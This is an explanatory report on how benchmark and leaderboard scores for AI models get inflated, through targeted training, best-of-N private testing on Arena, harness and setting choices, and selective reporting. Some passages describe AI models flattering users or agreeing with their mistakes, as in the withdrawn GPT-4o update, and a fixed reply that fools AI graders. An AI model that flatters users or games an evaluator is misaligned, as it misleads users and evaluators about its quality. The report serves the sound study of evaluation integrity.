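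There is less evidence that developers buy questions to raise one particular score. TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* mentions reports that AI companies pay experts large sums to write training examples for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, but names no company. According to the certification company AI CERTs, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors had worked to improve the rank of xAI's Grok 3 on a coding leaderboard. The data company Scale AI had allegedly supplied prompts resembling those on WebDev Arena, where users vote on web pages that models build. The chief executive of LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, called such data collection a normal part of model development.

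Developers can also select practice material instead of buying it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to do this for billions of web documents. The researchers convert the benchmark questions and a sample of documents into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They score each sampled document by how closely its numbers match those of the benchmark questions. They then train a small program to predict this score, run it on the remaining documents, and keep the ones that score highest. A document can score highly without containing any of the benchmark's questions.

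Contamination checks are designed to find training tasks that reuse or closely paraphrase test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from twelve groups of benchmarks, looking for shared wording, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check would not reject every training task that exercises the same skill as the test, and it should not, because then nobody could train a model to use a computer's command line and also test whether it can.

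### How much of a benchmark suite must a developer target?

Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of datasets, which should make them harder to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much harder. It treats the leaderboard as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates. Each dataset ranks the models by score, and the leaderboard combines those rankings or scores into a final order. A developer that trains its model on a dataset in effect bribes one voter to put that model first.

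When a leaderboard ranks models by average score, a model can catch up with the leader by training on only a few subjects. Suppose a model averages 70% on MMLU's 57 subjects and the leader averages 75%. The model needs $57 \times 5 = 285$ more points in total to draw level. If it scores 40% on its five worst subjects and training raises those scores to 100%, it gains $5 \times 60 = 300$ points.

A mean win rate is harder to raise. It is the share of other models that a model beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. Even an enormous gain on one subject helps only if the model overtakes rivals there, so the model has to do well on many subjects. Gordienko and colleagues also examined the median score and pairwise majority, which requires the winner to match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets.

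They calculated the smallest number of datasets each model would need to reach first place, using real scores from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The table gives the median across models.

| Ranking rule | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
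| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Strong models need less help than the median model to reach first place. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could rank first by average score with help on five subjects or fewer. One of the three already leads and needs no help. By mean win rate, only the leader (5%) could do so.

The study deliberately favours the developer by assuming that training on a dataset raises the score on it to 100% without lowering scores on others. This is closer to memorising leaked answers than to practising on similar questions. If practice added only 15 points per subject, the model in the example above would need to train on 19 subjects instead of five.

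Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P equals NP, which is an open question. They showed that the task is the same as shift bribery, a known problem about elections in which somebody pays chosen voters to move one candidate up their rankings.

The proof offers little practical protection. It concerns the worst case, and ordinary software found the exact answer for the two suites in the table. A developer also needs only a set it can afford, not the cheapest one. Making developers target more datasets protects better, and mean win rate required the most in both suites. However, under mean win rate, adding or removing a third model can change the order of two others. Partly for that reason, the organisers of HELM, the evaluation project that supplied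 the MMLU scores, chose the average score for a newer leaderboard in 2025.

### What judges reward

Arena's voters have no answer key, and while they can see a response's length and layout at a glance, checking a claim about tax law may take them an hour. A developer can therefore win votes by improving what voters notice first. Length and layout have a similar effect on the scores given by AI graders, which many benchmarks use because they are cheaper than people.

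*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) measured how answer length affects scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI grader compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The same model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be brief and 64.3% when it was told to be wordy.

Confidence and flattery also influence judges. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers written in an assertive tone. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reported that both people and AI graders sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one.

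Arena's researchers tried to separate style from content in *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024). Arena estimates each model's strength from the votes, and their method, called style control, adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z) ,$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, $\gamma$ is how much voters care about that, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Without the last term, a model that always writes long answers gets credit for their length in its estimated strength. With it, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than headings, lists or bold text.

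This correction covers only the features that Arena counts, so a flattering answer of ordinary length would keep its advantage. It may also remove some credit a model deserves, since some questions need a long answer.

Some attacks raise a model's rank without making its answers more appealing. Min and colleagues (2025) simulated vote rigging with past Arena votes and found that a few hundred fake votes could raise a model's rank. Huang and colleagues (2025) could identify which model wrote an anonymous answer more than 95% of the time, and estimated that about a thousand votes would be enough to change the ranking. Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that AI graders can be fooled too. They wrote a single fixed reply that ignored the question, and it got a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, even with the correction for length.

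### Practising on Arena's own questions

A developer with a model on Arena can collect the questions users ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena. The questions are useful practice because some of them recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Training on last month's questions is therefore partly practice on similar questions and partly a preview of the next test.

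Singh and colleagues tested how much this data could help. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of Arena data in the mix. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o grading each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

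| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. With 500 questions, chance could explain part of the difference between 42.7% and 49.9%, but not the rise from 23.5%. The researchers did not tune the training settings, so they regard these gains as a lower bound on what a developer could achieve.

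Arena replied that the experiment did not support any claim about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI grader and no human votes. The objection is reasonable. Raising the win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, but nobody has shown that human votes would produce the same gain. The trained models may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

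Singh and colleagues defend the test by noting that Arena itself published ArenaHard, and that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. But Goodhart's law applies to ArenaHard too, so the correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data to do well on it. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data can raise a model's score on questions from Arena, but weak evidence of how large the effect is on the live leaderboard.

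### When practice improves the product

Training for a benchmark is gaming, as defined earlier, to the extent that it raises the score by more than the ability. Transfer offers a way to estimate this. Train the model, then see how much it improves on other tests of the same ability, and divide that by its improvement on the benchmark:

$$T = \frac{\text{gain on other tests of the ability}}{\text{gain on the benchmark}} .$$

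In the earlier RepairTest example, drilling a model on small Python faults raised its benchmark score by ten points but its score on fresh, varied faults by only three, so $T$ is 0.3. Memorising the answers gives a $T$ of 0.

Practice tasks can teach a model skills that are useful beyond the test. Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* compares them with practice books for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A student who works through one learns algebra, but may also learn to pick C when in doubt, which helps only on the test. Chakra Labs sells practice tasks, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the distinction is a good one. Transfer also seems to vary by subject. One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them improves other abilities less.

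Whether gains on one test transfer to others depends heavily on which other tests one chooses. The newer models in the 2024 experiment had become better at multiple-choice questions, and this skill carried over from MMLU to ARC and HellaSwag when those tests listed the options, but not when they used the cloze format, which doesn't list them. A researcher who looked only at the multiple-choice versions would have concluded that transfer was excellent. A good check therefore has to change the form of the questions as well as their content.

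The same problem makes the Arena experiment hard to interpret. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and a model can learn to write clearer emails without learning more law. The flat MMLU score shows that Arena data did not make the model generally more capable, but its answers may still have been better for the people reading them. Researchers could test this by having people use the answers for a task of their own, such as fixing a spreadsheet, and checking how often the answers worked.

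Responding to criticism of its private testing, Arena argued that any sizeable gain in its score must come from substantial improvements to the model. That is close to true by definition if improvement means pleasing Arena's voters more. But many buyers want something else, such as correct answers, and for them a longer, more flattering reply could be worse than the one it replaced. Heiner uses the term "benchmaxxing" for training that raises the score in ways that differ from what users care about.

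Collecting more user votes may not reveal that a model flatters its users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The people who tried it before release had seemed to like it, so the change could easily have looked like an improvement in another round of votes. To detect the flattery, testers would need questions on which the user is wrong and a grader who knows the right answer.

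## Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can enter many versions of a model in Arena under invented names, wait for the votes, and release the version that scored highest. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of versions, and it lets the developer match voters' taste without working out what that taste is. Some of the gain in score is luck, which fades as more people vote. The rest lasts because voters prefer the chosen version. In 2025 Arena and its critics disagreed about how large the gain was and whether it mattered.

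### How votes become a score

A simple count of the votes each model won would flatter models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also appears in sports rankings. It gives each model a strength $\beta$ and, leaving out the correction for style, assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_B - \beta_A}} .$$

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. To put them on a more convenient scale, Arena multiplies each strength by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, and adds a constant. On that scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, and a model that leads by ten points should win 51.4%.

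Two models' scores can be compared even if the models were never matched directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes, and B beats C in 64%, the method places A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of votes between them.

Every score also contains some luck. If a model collects $n$ votes against opponents exactly as good as itself, its share of wins has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Near an even match, one point of Arena score changes the chance of winning by about 0.00144. Dividing the first number by the second gives the standard error of the score, in points:

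$$e \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The error is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Arena accounts for it in its ranks but not in its scores. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are better by a statistically clear margin, so several models can share a rank.

### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters the same model twice under two names, and its true score is 1,200. After 3,000 votes each, one copy might stand at 1,205 and the other at 1,197. A developer that publishes only the first has gained five points from nothing. Singh and colleagues prove that this winner's curse appears whenever the scores contain any random error. For $N$ identical versions, the expected gain is

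$$G = m_N \, e ,$$

where $m_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The best of fifty identical versions, with 3,000 votes each, therefore gains about $2.25 \times 6.3 = 14$ points. With 1,000 votes each it gains about 25.

In practice the versions differ. Developers try different training data, settings and final polish, and voters like some of the results more than others. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the expected gain over the average version becomes

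$$G = m_N \sqrt{s^2 + e^2} ,$$

and a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of it is real. The table compares identical versions with versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each version has 3,000 votes.

| Versions tested | Gain if identical, all luck | Gain if they differ | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
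| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

Real differences make the total gain much larger and the luck smaller. When some versions are clearly better than others, the winner usually won because it was better, so it did not need much luck as well. (Singh and colleagues put the gain in the bottom row at about 56 points, because they used a shortcut that overstates the maximum for numbers of this size.)

Even the real part of the gain can mislead anyone who uses the ranking to compare developers. Suppose company A's versions average 1,200 and company B's average 1,220. A tests ten and publishes the best, while B doesn't know it can do this and enters only one. On average, A's published score will be 1,232, and that version's true score will be 1,229. Voters do prefer A's released model to B's, but B's best version would have scored about 1,252 if B had also tested ten.

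### Twenty-seven versions from Meta

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, combined records of two million battles, Arena's term for paired comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena left private tests out of the data it released, so the researchers used a script to find them. From January to March 2025, the script started about 150 battles a day and asked both models who they were and who had trained them. Arena discards the vote when a model reveals its identity. As a further precaution, the script followed up with questions that both models should get right, such as the capital of England, and voted only for ties.

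In 5,864 battles, the researchers found 27 unreleased models that named Meta as their maker, ten that named Google and seven that named Amazon. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found none from a university. All of Meta's models appeared shortly before the company released Llama 4 in April.

A model's output about its own origin is weak evidence. Several unreleased models whose output named OpenAI or Google as their developer were Arena's own experiments, which the researchers recognised from the models' names. Twenty-seven models with the output "Llama, trained by Meta" just before a Llama release are much harder to dismiss, but individual attributions could be wrong. The period also coincided with Meta's launch, so the count overstates how much Meta tested compared with developers that were between releases.

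Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was older. On 14 November 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on Arena. A new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and a second experimental Gemini took first place the next day. Companies seldom build two leading models in a week, so Google had probably prepared several versions in parallel, but this doesn't show how many it had tested on Arena.

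The researchers from Cohere had a stake in the ranking. The study began in November 2024, when they noticed that Cohere's Aya Expanse was appearing in fewer battles than models from larger companies. They raised this with Arena and learned about private testing during the discussion. Their criticism of the other companies is unusually harsh for a research paper. This background is a reason to look closely at the choices behind their estimates, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic of best-of-N selection. Singh and colleagues published a version at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, whose abstract no longer names Meta. It refers to "one provider" that tested 27 versions before releasing a model in second place.

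### Two live tests and a simulation

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' private versions, so they entered some of their own. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that interprets images, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them.

The 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, which corresponds to a little over 1,000 votes by the formula above. Two identical models with that many votes will differ by about 12 points on average. The result therefore confirms that identical models can get different scores by chance, which nobody disputed.

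The second test is more informative. Cohere had two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well enough in internal tests to be candidates for release. One scored 1,059 and the other 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. The 38-point gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely, though possible, that luck alone produced it. Taken at face value, the gap implies that the true scores of such versions have a standard deviation of around 24 points, close to the 20 in the table. But a single pair gives only a very rough estimate, and Cohere's candidates may differ from each other more or less than Meta's do.

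The researchers also simulated larger tests, but the preprint reports the results inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from twenty. The two results can't come from the same simulation, because testing more versions never lowers the expected gain. The smaller figure is more believable because it requires a total standard deviation of about 27 points, which is in line with the live test, whereas the larger would require 65. The abstract of the published version doesn't give a simulated gain.

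### Unequal exposure and silent removals

Private testing also collects more user prompts, which the ArenaHard experiment suggested are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena's choice of models for each battle had a similar effect. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of the battles that the researchers sampled, while no model from the small company Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. These figures come from only 100 to 150 battles a day. OpenAI's 34% came from a sample of 100 battles the day after it released GPT-4.5. Arena deliberately shows new models more often so that their scores settle quickly, which explains part of such a peak. Totals over a longer period are better evidence of unequal access, and the researchers estimate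 that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data.

Their third complaint was that Arena had dropped many models without an announcement. Its public code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles by March and April 2025. These included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of those with downloadable weights.

Removing models can distort scores because the Bradley-Terry model treats old and new votes alike, even if the kinds of questions people ask have changed. The share of Arena questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was removed in 2023 would keep a score based mostly on English questions. Singh and colleagues simulated such a shift with four invented models and battles that moved from one kind of task to another.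 Removing one model halfway through changed the final order. But they gave their models extreme strengths and weaknesses. For example, one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation doesn't show how much removals affect Arena's ranking.

In another simulation, the researchers restricted which AI models could be compared directly, and some were ranked incorrectly. The Bradley-Terry model can rank two AI models that were never compared directly only if a chain of shared opponents connects them. As Arena retires old models, fewer of these chains remain.

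### Arena's reply

Arena answered within days. Its main objection was that the simulation graph showed only what happens to the largest of several random numbers, and that the researchers had chosen the spread of those numbers arbitrarily. This is correct, and the choice of spread strongly affects the result. In the table above, increasing the standard deviation of the true scores from zero to 20 points raises the gain from fifty versions from 14 points to 47. The revised preprint describes a simulation that generates individual votes and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, but the result still depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ.

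Arena's own simulation produced a gain of about 11 points from fifty tests with 3,000 votes each. That is close to the 14 points calculated above, so the two sides largely agree on how much luck adds. But *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, explains that the simulation used identical submissions. Assuming no true differences between submissions is also a choice, and it makes the gain as small as possible.

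In the same note, Arena defends leaving those differences out. It argues that if fifty versions really differ, helping a developer find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying, more broadly, that if testing before release helps developers satisfy the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". The argument is good when a company is choosing a chatbot for casual conversation, because 43 of the 47 points in the bottom row of the table reflect a version that voters will go on preferring. It is weaker for a buyer who wants correct answers, because choosing among fifty versions by votes favours whatever voters reward, even if the developer never trained on an Arena question.

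Arena also argued that the bias disappears because users keep voting after the model's release. More votes do gradually remove the advantage that came from luck, but not the advantage that came from real differences between versions. Suppose the winner of fifty identical versions starts with 3,000 votes and a 14-point advantage due to luck. If those votes still count, the advantage falls to about eight points after 5,000 total votes and to 1.4 after 30,000, but by then the developer has already announced the model's rank.

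Arena pointed out that the identical copies in the live test had scores with overlapping margins of error, and said there was no evidence that their ranks would differ. It also rightly complained that the original preprint left out the margins, which the revised version includes. Under Arena's ranking rule, the two copies might well have shared a rank. But newspapers and launch posts often quote a model's score or its position in the list, and four other models were listed between the copies.

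Singh and colleagues had called private testing an unstated policy that favoured certain companies. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, if Arena had capacity. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This is a fair answer to the charge that Arena turned Cohere away, but it is less convincing on secrecy. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers could test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy did not. Cohere hadn't tested any versions privately before the study, and its researchers said they had learned of the practice by asking.

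Arena had a stronger objection to one of the data figures. The study had reported that open-source models made up about 9% of the data, but Arena objected that this left out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download under a licence with restrictions. With those models included, Arena put the share at 40.9%. The revised preprint counts the two groups separately, at 8.9% and 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

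In its first public response, Arena said it published only the score of the model a company released. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who follows language models closely, objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this did not address the criticism. A company can follow Arena's rule by releasing whichever version scored highest, and it still gets the full benefit of the selection. Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of versions its maker had tested and the scores of those it had dropped. Readers who knew the number of versions and votes could at least estimate how much of a score was luck.

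### Llama 4 Maverick

Arena's rule depends on the ranked model being the same as the released one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model entered Arena in second place, but users who downloaded it couldn't see why it ranked so high. Arena had ranked a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had adapted for conversation.

In a statement on 8 April, reposted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers, added the downloadable version to the ranking, and promised to change its policy. It did not accuse Meta of lying, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". Still, a reader who saw Maverick in second place and downloaded it got a different model from the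 one ranked there. The phone makers' benchmark modes had misled buyers in much the same way.

Some critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, he attributed outsiders' failure to reproduce the results to differences between the cloud services running the model. This plausibly explains some of the gaps, since a new model often performs worse until services have set it up properly. It doesn't explain Llama 4's second place on Arena, because the model tested there was a different one.

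The best-known insider account comes from Yann LeCun, who spoke to the Financial Times in early 2026. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Zuckerberg then reorganised the company's AI work and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, in charge of a new laboratory.

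LeCun's account fits what Arena had found but is broader, because he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That is best-of-N selection done separately for each test. Suppose one version of a model scores 80% on mathematics and 60% on coding, and another scores 65% and 75%. If a company publishes 80% and 75%, both scores are real, but no single model achieved both. LeCun did not say that Meta had trained on test questions, so his account doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial. He was also leaving to start his own company, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes the same interview as sharply critical of how Meta ran its AI research, so his description of the benchmarks is credible mainly because it matches what outsiders had already seen.

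### What Arena allows now

Arena's rules are now stricter about which model appears in the ranking. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score at launch through early access to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and to make the model publicly available within two weeks. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ, or if public access ends within 30 days. Under these rules, Arena would have removed the experimental Maverick if somebody had noticed that it differed from the released version.

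The policy openly permits best-of-N selection. Developers may test several versions before release if Arena has capacity, and Arena gives them the results privately. They can also withdraw an unreleased version before its test ends, but nobody can stop a public model's test once it has begun. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and suggested a limit of three at a time. Arena has done neither. It does publish a list of retired models, as they asked, and it now samples public models at roughly equal rates, with exceptions to keep the ranking accurate and the site pleasant to use.

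Arena deals with the luck by marking a score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough fresh votes. This rule is broader than the one Arena planned in April 2025, which applied only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The final rule is a sensible remedy for the 14 points in the example above, particularly if Arena drops the earlier votes, which the policy does not require. It does not address the 43 points from choosing a version to suit the voters.

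University researchers launched Arena in May 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), their paper describing the platform, committed them to making its data and code available. By September 2025, Arena had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, according to Contrary Research. Some of the developers it ranks are now its customers. Private tests are useful to these developers, and Arena shares users' conversations from the tests to help them improve their models. Publishing every score would make testing less attractive to them, so Arena has a commercial reason to keep the results private, but it also has a reason to protect the ranking's reputation.

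Arena concludes in its policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard because the scoring code and a fraction of the votes are public. Outsiders can check whether the published votes produce the published scores, but only Arena and the developer know how many versions were tested before the one in the ranking.

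## Choosing the test conditions and the results to report

A developer that tests only one version of its model can still end up with several scores to choose from. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, published two accurate results for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model played the same games both times, but with different software around it.

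### The harness

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses features of OpenAI's service to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. The table shows Astra's score at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

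| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote but did not disclose Sol's.

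An earlier dispute about SWE-bench Verified also concerned the choice of harness. Reiter recounts that Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 model on the benchmark and got a score of about 30%, compared with the 48.9% OpenAI had published. Cuadron had used OpenHands, which lets the model decide its next step, while OpenAI had used Agentless, which leads it through a fixed sequence. Reiter calls OpenAI's choice gaming, though he concedes that it could perhaps be justified. He also suspects that OpenAI filtered the original benchmark in the way that best suited its models, but he offers no evidence for this.

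### Prompts, tools and thinking time

Extra instructions can help a model avoid mistakes that a particular benchmark penalises. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, fails any solution that changes files outside the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* discloses that the company told Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. The instructions resembled those in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and the company said it had not optimised them for the test. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced such edits by its Claude Fable 5.1, but reported the model's score without it. On the larger version of the benchmark, Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. Neither company published how much the instructions changed its model's score, so outsiders can't tell whether they account for Astra's lead.

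Tools help most when a model can use them to check its work. In BenchCAD, a model looks at pictures of a machine part and writes code that draws it in three dimensions. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the drawn shape overlaps the original. Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 without tools and 0.843 with them. On GDP.pdf, a set of questions about professional documents, tools made almost no difference (85.4% without and 85.1% with them).

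More thinking usually raises a score, but not always. Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort because it made more small, unrequested changes at higher settings. OpenAI's launch table reports the best score at any effort. Choosing the setting after seeing the test results is a form of best-of-N selection, which adds a little luck to the score. A draft of the table that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches the maximum-effort run above, but the published version gave 99.9%, which matches the high-effort run.

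Customers may not be able to use the setting that produced a published score. Meta's best results for Muse Spark 1.3 came from a "max" mode that it was still holding back for safety testing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. The gap in scores between modes can be large. *Life After Llama* reports that the first Muse Spark scored 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam in an independent test of its "Thinking" mode, while Meta reported 58% in "contemplating" mode.

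### Several attempts, or a vote

On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If a model had the same chance $p$ of solving every task, and its attempts were independent, its success rate within $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If Sol had the same chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved 96% of them within four attempts. It solved only 69%, so it must have failed many of the same tasks each time. A score from four attempts is useful to someone who can easily tell which attempt worked, but it overstates how often the first answer will be right. OpenAI put the single-attempt figures in its main table and gave the others in the text.

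In majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer. This raises the score when the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME mathematics competition with one answer per problem and 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers. In February 2025, xAI's launch chart for Grok 3 showed the model's score with 64 votes beside the single-answer score of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which was higher than Grok 3's own single-answer score.

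Averaging is different. Anthropic usually averages five separate runs, which makes a score less noisy without making it higher.

### Dropped questions, time limits and safeguards

Leaving out faulty tasks usually raises a score, even when the reason is good. In April 2025, OpenAI reported 54.6% for GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified after dropping 23 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on its systems, and said the score would be 52.1% if those tasks counted as failures. In ProgramBench, a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original programs did poorly on the hidden tests, and it also removed the six-hour time limit. Fable 5.1's ProgramBench score of 87.6% is a reasonable result, but it isn't comparable to a score on all 200 tasks.

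Limits on time or steps lower the scores of models that work slowly. OpenAI built a test from 20 recent browser vulnerabilities and found that Sol scored 5.5% under a 300-turn limit, but 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

Safeguards can also lower a score. Anthropic sells one model under two names: Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5.1, which has fewer and is for vetted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. The previous pair scored 84.3% and 88.0% on an older version of the test. R&D World reported that the gap arose because some tasks set off a safeguard that handed the work to a weaker model. The relevant score is the one for the product the reader can buy. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks,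 but OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. Most customers cannot use Astra for that work.

### The scores given to rivals

Four AI companies released models within a few days of each other in September 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares their launch scores on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks: 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for OpenAI's Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On these scores, Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic was well behind.

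The test conditions make that ranking doubtful. According to Tenten, a digital agency, Meta used mini-swe-agent, a simple public harness, at maximum effort. OpenAI published Astra's best result at any effort. Anthropic averaged five runs and complained that the hidden tests had rejected some valid solutions from Fable 5.1. The top three models are also within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks.

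Companies often copy their rivals' scores instead of running the tests themselves. Google (2026), for example, took most rivals' results for an earlier Gemini launch from the companies that made the models, using the highest thinking setting where it could. Marie sees nothing wrong with this if the conditions match, and it avoids relying on a competitor who may set up a rival's model badly. But the same model can have very different scores in different companies' tables, as happened with two models released before that September.

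| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSWE | – | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

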